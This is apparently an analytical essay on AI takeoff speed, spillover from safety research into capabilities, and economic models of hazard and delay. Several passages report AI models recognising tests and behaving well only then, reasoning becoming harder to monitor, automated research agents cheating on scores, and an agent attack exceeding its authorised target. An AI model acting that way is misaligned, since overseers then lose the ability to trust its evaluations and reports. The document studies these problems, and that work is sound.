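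*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found an earlier acceleration. Epoch compared how well different curves predicted later scores on four measures of capability, and three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A better training method can therefore speed up progress without any feedback from AI doing research. METR itself warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

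### How a doubled pace could become a hard takeoff

METR's finding and Cunningham's can both be right. With an *r* of 1 and a gain of 9% per index point, a 1% improvement in software leads to another of about 0.56%, then another of about 0.31%, and so on, for a total that approaches 2.3%. Feedback this strong could eventually more than double the pace of progress, but it would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips.

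If each 1% improvement led to another 0.9%, the total would approach 10%, and progress could become ten times as fast as without feedback. A true intelligence explosion requires each improvement to lead to another at least as large, but a takeoff might become hard before that.

A hard takeoff would require far more than a doubling of the pace of progress. If the path from human-level AI to superintelligence would have taken ten years at the old pace, doubling the pace would shorten it to five. Completing it in six months would require progress 20 times as fast. Forethought expects AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of progress into years or months, a range that includes both slow and hard takeoffs. Lifland estimated about one year for a race at nearly full speed.

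Forecasters disagree about how likely a large acceleration is. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, specialists gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with software efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. After METR's report, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is less than METR found.

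A hard takeoff without intervention is plausible, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it is likely. The feedback is real and probably getting stronger, but how strong it must be to cause a hard takeoff depends on quantities that nobody outside the AI companies can measure well. This uncertainty supports the Institute for Progress's advice to prepare for a slowdown before anyone knows whether one is necessary.

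### Measurements that would narrow the disagreement

The most useful experiment would compare the same researchers working with and without AI. The Decoder reports that METR considers such a trial hard to organise but extremely informative. METR has developed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which shows when AI agents become more expensive than people for a research task. This helps measure what AI can do alone, but not how much AI speeds up the people who use it.

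Companies could already publish some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on the computing power used to train models since 2024, which would give a better estimate of how fast software is improving. They also want to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With both, outsiders could estimate *r* much more accurately.

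A company could test how much a shortage of chips would limit automated research by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, but AI could supply some of the extra labour. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone made little difference, automated research would probably be limited in the same way.

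Better surveys would help too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey revealed little about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the wording was poor. The report also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommends larger samples, more precise answer options and other evidence that would reveal an acceleration earlier.

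Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could provide another test. The company could compare how much its researchers achieve with the older model during the wait with how much they achieve afterwards. If it also measured both models on a capability index, it could directly estimate the research gain per point. Two weeks may be too short for a precise estimate, but the company could repeat the comparison with each new model and see whether the gain is approaching 15%.

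## Does safety research lower risk more than it speeds up AI?

Safety research can make AI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it can also make AI more capable, which brings takeoff closer and leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a project lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19% but brings takeoff forward by two weeks. The project does more good than harm only if two more weeks of preparation would have lowered the chance by less than one percentage point.

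Anyone who hopes to make AI safe without slowing progress needs safety work to succeed and its spillover, the resulting gain in capability, to be small.

### How safety work makes AI more capable

Safety research speeds up AI most directly through sales. People pay more for a model that does what they ask, and the company can spend the extra income on chips and researchers.

Safety researchers also invent training methods that turn out to have other uses. For example, some work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge. One approach is to give feedback on each step of a model's reasoning as well as on its final answer. The same feedback makes models better at mathematics, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) observes that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for work of this kind.

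Learning how models work can help capability researchers too. If an interpretability team finds out why a model loses track of long documents, engineers can use that knowledge to build a better model.

### Learning from human feedback

The best-known case of spillover from safety research to AI progress is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people several answers from a model and ask which is best. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards solving harder problems, such as training AI to give correct answers that people can't check. RLHF also made chatbots more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. According to one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its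 launch.

Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because models that simply imitated good answers did nearly as well. He also expected companies to adopt it eventually whatever safety researchers did. He later added a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thought avoiding RLHF would also have had a downside, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed.

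A critic in the comments on Christiano's post found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3, and compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capability research. Others gave more credit to the free and simple chat interface. Christiano's side cited comparisons of two otherwise similar OpenAI models, only one of which used RLHF, that showed a real but modest improvement. Those comparisons are uncertain because the two models may also have been trained on different data.

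The disagreement was smaller than it first seemed. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. A reply estimated that such an increase might bring human-level AI forward by one to two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would shorten timelines three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI. That would raise the reply's estimate of one to two weeks to three to ten weeks.

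All these figures are guesses, but a few weeks is significant. Lifland expected a 14-day waiting period at Anthropic to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. One spillover as large as ChatGPT could cancel out that delay.

Few safety projects lead to anything like ChatGPT, however. Christiano argued that safety researchers usually contribute little to capability because there are few of them and they aren't trying to. Suppose 5% of AI researchers work on safety, and each adds a fifth as much to capability as a capability researcher does. They would then account for about 1% of capability progress, or less than three weeks over five years. The AI Futures Project also assumed a ratio of one fifth when it treated 25% of computing power for safety as equivalent to another 5% for capability.

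Another commenter objected that if Christiano's work did no lasting harm because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, it had no lasting benefit for safety either. The reply was that developing it sooner still matters. This is true, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. RLHF was worthwhile if safety researchers gained more from having it early than everyone lost by having ChatGPT early, and nobody has measured either.

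### A checklist for researchers

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a way to spot such problems in advance. They think safety research should improve safety relative to general capability. By this standard, a method that adds five points to a model's safety score and nothing to its general ability would be better than one that adds ten points to both.

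Researchers apply the test by answering a list of questions about their own work. They explain how the work improves safety more than general capability and describe one way it might speed up dangerous AI. They also say whether it helps with general goals such as planning, efficiency or following clear instructions, and whether it makes AI safer only by making AI more capable.

RLHF would have done badly on this checklist, since it makes models more helpful and better at following instructions. Christiano would probably not accept that as a reason to avoid it. He warned that safety researchers who stayed away from everything useful would have little practical experience when they needed to implement more ambitious methods. A simpler weakness of the checklist is that people tend to judge their own work generously.

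### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace these judgements with measurements. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They combined these results into a single capability score for each model, using the weighting that best separated the models. The score captured about 71% of the variation between the models' results.

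They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. In this selection of their results, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

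| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
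| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with model capability. A company could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. On other benchmarks, more capable models did worse. They agreed with users more readily and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

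The formula used to score a test can matter as much as the test's subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is 50% confident in every answer and right half the time, while another is 90% confident and right 80% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. But the second gets a better Brier score, a common measure based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome. It scores 0.17 against the first model's 0.25, where lower is better, because it answers more questions correctly. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and calibration as measured by the Brier score, but only 0.20 with a measure that removes this advantage.

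### What these correlations can't tell us

A correlation of this kind describes how safety scores change as models become more capable. It doesn't measure spillover, which is the change in capability caused by safety work. To measure spillover, researchers would have to test a model's general ability before and after applying a safety method to it.

Even the effect of capability on safety is hard to isolate, because newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training. If companies worked harder to train flattery out of their largest models, those models might flatter less even if size itself made them flatter more. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good, either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

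Correlations are still useful for choosing what to work on. If a problem shrinks as models grow, researchers may do more good by working on one that persists or gets worse.

The closest thing to a repetition of this work is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which used newer models and different tests. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, mostly on how they behave as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Models that did better on two exams of general knowledge also tended to complete more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44, which weakened to −0.16 in a larger sample of 40 models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability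 and safety.

These results support the view that capability alone won't make AI behave safely. They also show how unreliable small samples are. Wang and colleagues found a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, but it disappeared when they looked at 18 models.

Another problem is that a model can do well on one safety test and badly on another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused several of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues had found to be fairly independent of capability. Scores on many of them barely correlated, except for three that all tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards. In Wang and colleagues' study, a small Llama model had the best score on a test of harmful tasks and the worst score for recognising harmless behaviour. The harmful-tasks test counts a failed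 attempt as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent.

### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

Some companies say they build advanced AI partly because safety researchers need it. Anthropic said in 2023 that this belief was a major reason it exists. If the belief is correct, much of the progress these companies make is spillover from safety research.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* tested the claim on 477 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. An AI model judged whether each main result had required the most capable systems of its time. It judged that only 13 (2.7%) had. For about 64%, weaker models or no models were enough. For the remaining third, stronger models improved the work, but researchers could establish the main result with weaker ones.

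The share of safety papers that needed a frontier model varied by field. None of the 43 theoretical papers needed one, and about 87% of interpretability papers needed no more than a weaker model. Papers on controlling and monitoring AI had the highest share, at about 9%, probably because it's hard to test safeguards on a model too weak to get around them. Across all fields, the share was 2.7%, compared with 7.3% among the most cited papers.

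This is good evidence that safety research doesn't generally need frontier models. It doesn't show that research on weaker models is enough to make stronger ones safe, because a paper can establish its main result on a small model and still have little bearing on a superintelligence. The classification also relies on one AI model's judgement, although the study compared it with some manual classifications.

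### An experiment with automated researchers

The best evidence that safety research can succeed comes from Anthropic's experiment with AI agents that look for better training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, invented claims and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, they picked a small, freely available model and three to five benchmarks.

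Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It shared the result with the others before trying something new. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and a method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

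A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so closing 40%, 40% and 10% of three gaps gives about 25%. A method that made no improvement on even one benchmark scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't win by concentrating on the easiest.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their leading methods beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In two of the runs on flattery, however, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

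Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest wasn't equal, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but no chance to test and improve it, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can quickly produce promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for each human researcher.

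Starting the agents off with a human idea didn't help them. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a behavioural audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A weaker model had helped to align a stronger one, which any plan to automate safety research depends on. But the stronger model was only slightly more capable, and the audit covered only faults that people already knew how to look for.

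The experiment provides little evidence about spillover, because its tests of general ability were meant to detect losses. Even if the training methods that reduce deception have little spillover, the agent that searches for them may have a lot, because it could presumably also search for methods that improve mathematics. Chen and colleagues have published their code.

### Harder faults and undetected mistakes

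The agents succeeded where feedback was quick. They tried roughly 150 methods for a fault in at most two days. If a fault appeared only after an AI had worked on a task for three days, the same five agents would need about 90 days to run 150 tests. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capability.

The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score, and none of the cheating affected the reported methods. But these agents weren't trying hard to hide it, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

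Honest agents can be wrong too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set aside the possibility that AI sabotages the research or that nobody finds a solution. They argue that automated research could still produce a convincing safety assessment with serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. Developers would then go ahead with confidence, whereas developers who find no solution at least know that they have failed. Benchmarks protected Chen and colleagues from much of this danger, but many important alignment questions have no benchmark.

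### Tests and monitoring are getting weaker

Developers have become better at fixing some faults, but it has also become harder to tell whether a fault is gone. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

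That would be an impressive improvement on a fault that had already caused harm. But Astra could recognise tests about half the time, as Rodriguez reported. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published tests without being aligned. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, also doubted how much its own tests of Astra could show, according to Transformer. Apollo had faced the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't consider the results much evidence either way, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

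The other main check is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said this was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. There was encouraging evidence for this method in March 2026. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which 13 models couldn't reliably control their written reasoning, even when researchers told them to.

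Six months later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor Astra through its reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the evidence that such models can evade monitoring comes mostly from tests in which researchers instructed them to, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. So Astra may well behave better than earlier models, but people are less able to check.

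### Why fixing known faults may not lower the risk

A test provides less evidence of alignment when models can recognise it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test, and a misaligned one passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is aligned rises to 83%. But if a misaligned model recognises the test half the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 60% of the time, and a pass raises the chance of alignment to only about 63%.

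Fixing the faults that a test reveals can make this worse. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they may remove the misalignment, or they may only train it to behave well in situations that resemble the test. Hidden benchmarks such as those in Chen's experiment help developers tell which has happened, as long as the model can't recognise them as tests.

Rare faults are also hard to detect. If a model never misbehaves in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, it would fail 10,000 times in a day of a million tasks.

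The most serious problem is that stronger systems may have faults that weaker ones don't. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents can't work on a fault that has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Harms argued that researchers can't find takeover plans in a model that can't make them. Progress on known faults still prevents harm now, and some of the methods may carry over to new ones. But if new capabilities create danger faster than researchers remove it, safety scores could rise every year while the danger also rises.

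### How much companies spend on safety

Companies mostly describe their spending on safety research in vague terms instead of publishing figures, which makes it harder to judge whether the research can keep up. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no figure, and the efforts included informing the public and campaigning for regulation. OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's use of tools for outside customers at "significant compute cost".

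Frontier companies contributed to about 36% of the safety publications with known affiliations in the 2019–2025 sample, and to 52% of the highly cited ones. These figures measure the companies' share of published safety research, not the share of their own resources that goes to safety.

The number of safety staff will also become less informative as AI does more of the work. A company could keep 10% of its researchers on safety while devoting 99% of its automated research to capability. Companies would also need to publish how they divide computing power between safety and capability, with a clear rule for projects that serve both. Otherwise, a company could count training a more obedient and more profitable model as safety spending.

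### Work with small spillovers

Safety research probably speeds up AI least when it restrains or inspects a model without teaching it anything new. Examples are removing knowledge useful for weapons, making a model resist jailbreaks, looking for hidden faults and protecting the model from theft. Even this work can have commercial effects, since a company that can monitor its agents reliably may let them do more.

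Interpretability is harder to judge. It rarely needs a frontier model, but understanding in detail how models think could eventually help people build better ones. The safety work that speeds up AI most is probably work that makes models more helpful, more accurate or easier to train on difficult tasks, and work that automates research itself. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do all of this anyway, so an extra safety researcher in these areas probably does less good and less harm.

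A useless safety project wastes researchers' time even if it does nothing to speed up AI. Scalable oversight may speed up AI a lot and still be necessary, if people can't align a superintelligence without some way to judge its work.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Researchers could measure much of the spillover directly. They would train two copies of the same model with the same computing power, add the safety method to only one, and test both on safety and general ability. If a capability index normally rises 12 points a year and the method adds half a point, its direct spillover is about two weeks of progress. Companies could do this for every major method, and outside evaluators could check the results. The experiment wouldn't measure extra investment of the kind that followed ChatGPT, so companies would also have to estimate how much the method adds to their revenue.

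Measuring the benefit is harder, because it depends on systems that don't exist yet. Before a new generation of models is trained, safety researchers could predict which faults it will have and which of their methods will still work, and somebody else could then test the models. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI on past generations to make such forecasts. If researchers repeatedly predicted and prevented the next generation's faults, there would be much better reason to trust their work on the one after that.

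The tests would have to be hard for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) place models in a simulated AI company as research assistants. They look for sabotage of safety research and measure whether the models can distinguish the simulation from real use. Regular scores could show whether safety is keeping up with capability. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, already ranks frontier models on capability and risk, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. But its risk index averages six tests, so it can improve even if the most dangerous behaviour gets worse.

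Successful safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, while spillover into AI capabilities shortens the time available to prepare. These effects are in different units, so even with perfect measurements, comparing them also requires knowing how much an extra week lowers the chance of catastrophe.

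## How much risk a month of delay removes

Weeks of delay and advances in safety research are easier to compare in a common unit. Economists who study catastrophes use hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. A delay adds time in which the catastrophe could happen, while safety research lowers the hazard. In the models of AI risk below, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

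### From hazard to probability

Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards, so twelve months at 0.01 each make 0.12. The chance of catastrophe that year is slightly lower, about 11%, because a catastrophe in March rules out another in June. For a cumulative hazard *H*, the probability is 1 − e^(−*H*).

The gap between the two numbers widens as the danger grows. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because e^(−1.386) is 0.25. Halving that hazard lowers the chance to 50%, not 37.5%. Halving the hazard three more times lowers the chance to 29%, then 16%, then 8%.

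### State hazard and step hazard

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes the danger of staying at one level of technology (state hazard) from the danger of moving to the next (step hazard). State hazard accumulates each month, because a model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions in two years of use than in one. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and does not depend on how long the advance takes.

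Suppose takeoff lasts 18 months, models in use add an average state hazard of 0.02 a month, and all the advances together add a step hazard of 0.3. The cumulative hazard is 0.66, so the chance of catastrophe is 48%. If governments stretch the takeoff to 30 months and nobody learns anything about safety, state hazard rises from 0.36 to 0.6, step hazard stays at 0.3, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 59%. If people instead use the extra year to halve both hazards throughout the takeoff, the chance falls to 36%.

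A slowdown therefore lowers the risk in this example only if people learn enough to make up for the longer exposure.

### Gan's model of a takeoff

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan modeled both hazards for one AI company. Takeoff begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI dominates the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements, and Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

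The company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, which get 45%, 50% and 5% at full speed. Its total computing power, *K*, doubles every six months. If *x* is the share for capability research, capability *F* rises at the speed

φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

The square root means that research needs four times as much computing power to go twice as fast. φ(*F*) describes how much AI of capability *F* speeds up research. It rises tenfold during takeoff, which is how the model represents recursive self-improvement.

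Safety knowledge, *S*, grows each month by

σ × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/0.05))

Here *s* is the share of computing power used for safety research, and σ is safety productivity. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because people also learn from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so raising *s* from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

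Knowledge lowers both kinds of hazard by the same proportion. The total hazard each month is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*)

In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research with the usual share of the company's computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Halving the hazard takes about eight months at that rate, or 2.9 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety.

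### Starting a year late

Suppose the company does only safety research for the first year, while its computing power quadruples. One eighth of the new total equals half of the old one, so when capability research resumes, the company can follow its original path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. The same holds at every later stage, because the company always has four times the computing power it would have had at that stage without the delay. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late, and seven eighths of the computing power is free for safety research or customers.

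A company that went back to using half of its computing power for capability research would do that research twice as fast as it had planned for that stage. This speedup is the overhang that critics of a pause fear. Gan's company avoids it by using the extra computing power for other work.

### What a year of learning achieves

Waiting at the start of takeoff adds little risk in this model because early AI isn't very dangerous. At full speed, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, and three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months.

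Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both that hazard never exceeds 0.0492 a month and that no milestone arrives more than a year late. This hazard limit is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, close to the 1% in the AI Futures Project's example. The one-year limit represents a rival that might catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. Lowering it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, or at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety research. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

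One policy starts with a year of nothing but safety research. The company then follows the original path and gives safety all its spare computing power. This works as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. At the assumed productivity, it is 2%. Comparing 8% with 75% understates the benefit, because the 75% is for the assumed productivity, and going at full speed would be more dangerous if research were less productive.

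Customers get nothing for two and a half years. Gan puts their loss at 13% of the value of AI services over five years. This seems low because the services improve and expand so quickly that most of the value comes in the later years. The model assumes that the company's computing power keeps growing throughout, but a real company would struggle to buy chips for 30 months with no income from customers.

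If a regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a milder policy would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21% of its computing power to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers for the rest of takeoff. Customers would lose 4.1% of five years' services, and the risk would be about 8%.

### From 75% to 10%

The same arithmetic gives the delay needed to reach a chosen level of risk. A 10% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105. Reducing the hazard from 1.386 to that level is about a 13-fold cut, or 3.7 halvings. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the delay is about 11 months.

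With safety research half as productive, each halving takes twice as long, and the delay grows to 22 months. It also depends on how the company uses its computing power while it waits:

| Use of computing power during the delay | Time to halve hazard | Delay to get from 75% to 10% | Delay at half the productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on safety | 2.9 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 55% on safety, 45% for customers | 3.7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
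| 5% on safety, as usual | 8 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| All for customers | 16 months | 60 months | 120 months |

These calculations assume that after the wait, the company follows its original path with its usual safety share. They also leave out the state hazard during the wait. At the assumed productivity, including it would raise the final risk from 10% to about 11% in the top row and 14% in the bottom row.

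The last column keeps the full-speed risk at 75%. A more natural assumption may be that AI is as dangerous as before but safety research protects people less. In that case, Gan finds that halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%. Reducing it to 10% then takes 4.7 halvings, or about 28 months with all computing power used for safety.

The productivity of safety research therefore matters at least as much as the length of the delay. At the assumed productivity, 11 months of undivided safety work fits within a one-year lead over a rival. If safety research is half as productive, none of the versions in the table fits within that lead.

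### Why early months count for more

At the beginning of takeoff, a one-month delay lowers the risk from 75% to about 72% if safety research keeps its usual share of computing power. If the company gives capability research's share to safety for that month, the risk falls to about 68%, and if it puts all its computing power into safety, the risk falls to about 67%.

Delay removes less risk as takeoff continues. On Gan's full-speed path, a short pause with the usual safety share raises the risk if it begins at about month 16 or later. By then the current model is already very dangerous, so pausing adds a lot of state hazard, and there is less danger ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

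This seems to conflict with Amodei's view that time becomes more valuable as models come to resemble the dangerous ones. Gan tests this by letting safety productivity triple during takeoff. Even then, the best time for a year-long pause is the very beginning, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer. But if half of what people learn also becomes obsolete as AI advances from the start of takeoff to the end, the pause works best at about month nine, when it lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% if it comes at the start.

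### The safety floor

Gan also examines a rule called a safety floor, which moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves capability research unchanged, so every capability arrives on its original date. This analysis is the closest formal test of the view that safety research can reduce the danger without slowing progress.

The floor lowers the risk by 29.1 percentage points, from 75% to about 46%. In Gan's equations, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk by the same amount. Customers' share then drops from 45% to 25%, and safety knowledge grows 62% faster. By the end of takeoff, the hazard is about 38% of what it would otherwise have been.

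With the floor, customers would lose about a quarter of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff. They would lose nothing afterwards, so the loss over five years is less than 1%, compared with 13% for the strictest learn-first policy, but the floor also removes much less risk.

The floor's benefit depends almost entirely on how productive safety research is. At half the assumed productivity, the floor lowers the risk by 14.9 points, and at a quarter, by 7.4. If safety research has no effect, the floor leaves the risk unchanged. It can't raise the risk, because nobody spends longer at any level of capability.

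Spillover from safety research to capability weakens the result only slightly. If computing power spent on safety advances capability a fifth as much as computing power spent on capability research, the floor still lowers the risk by 27.7 points in the model. With a 25% safety share, this spillover would make capability research about 4% faster at a given level of AI. The model doesn't include spillover in which a safety method attracts more money to the whole industry, as may have happened after ChatGPT.

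### Spending safety computing power early

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) supposes that customers give up 11.5% of the value of AI services during takeoff, or about two months of service, to allow for safety research. A constant safety share of 14.8% then lowers the risk from 75% to 57.7%.

The same sacrifice lowers the risk more if the company does most of the extra safety research early. In the best schedule Gan found, safety gets more than a third of computing power at first, then less at each stage until its share returns to 5% at about month 15, when AI is halfway through its rise in capability. This schedule lowers the risk to 51% without delaying any capability. Early safety work protects people at every later stage, and customers lose less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with at that point.

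For someone who puts the full-speed risk at 25%, the same method lowers it to about 14%. On either estimate, safety research removes a substantial part of the danger without slowing AI. But takeoff remains far from safe, even under the model's assumption that safety research is fairly productive.

If customers gave up 69% of their services during the takeoff, safety research could lower the risk from 75% to 30% without slowing capability research. If the company could also slow capability research, the risk would fall to 21%, with no milestone more than three months late. As customers lose more, taking each further unit of computing power from them does more harm, and a short delay becomes the less harmful way to reduce risk.

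### Who should give up the computing power

Gan compares two sources of extra computing power for safety research, capability research and customers, by how much hazard each removes for a given loss to customers. Taking it from capability research can cause customers a large loss because they wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research frees up when takeoff ends. In the main scenario, taking one percentage point from capability research delays the end of takeoff by about three days. If customers can use all the freed computing power immediately, taking the extra safety computing power from them instead removes more hazard for the same loss.

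The answer reverses when capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, because it can then give up a percentage point with less delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its capability research may be above that level. According to Gan, paying customers received at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so capability research's share could still be below 64%. If it isn't, Anthropic would lose least by slowing its capability research slightly to get more safety.

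The safety floor may also cause delay in a way the model leaves out. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing regardless of sales, but companies buy chips partly with customers' money. A company that cut its services by a quarter might have to buy fewer chips later, which would slow capability research.

### If safety research achieves less

Gan compares the safety floor with several pacing proposals. Apart from the floor, which causes no delay, each rule delays some milestone by a year. The table shows how each rule changes the risk in percentage points, starting from 75% in every case:

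| Rule | Productivity as assumed | Half | A quarter | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of computing power for safety, 8% for capability research, the rest for customers | −58.6 | −34.7 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| One-year pause, with capability research's share moved to safety | −54.8 | −35.0 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| One-year pause, with all computing power for customers | −12.3 | −8.2 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
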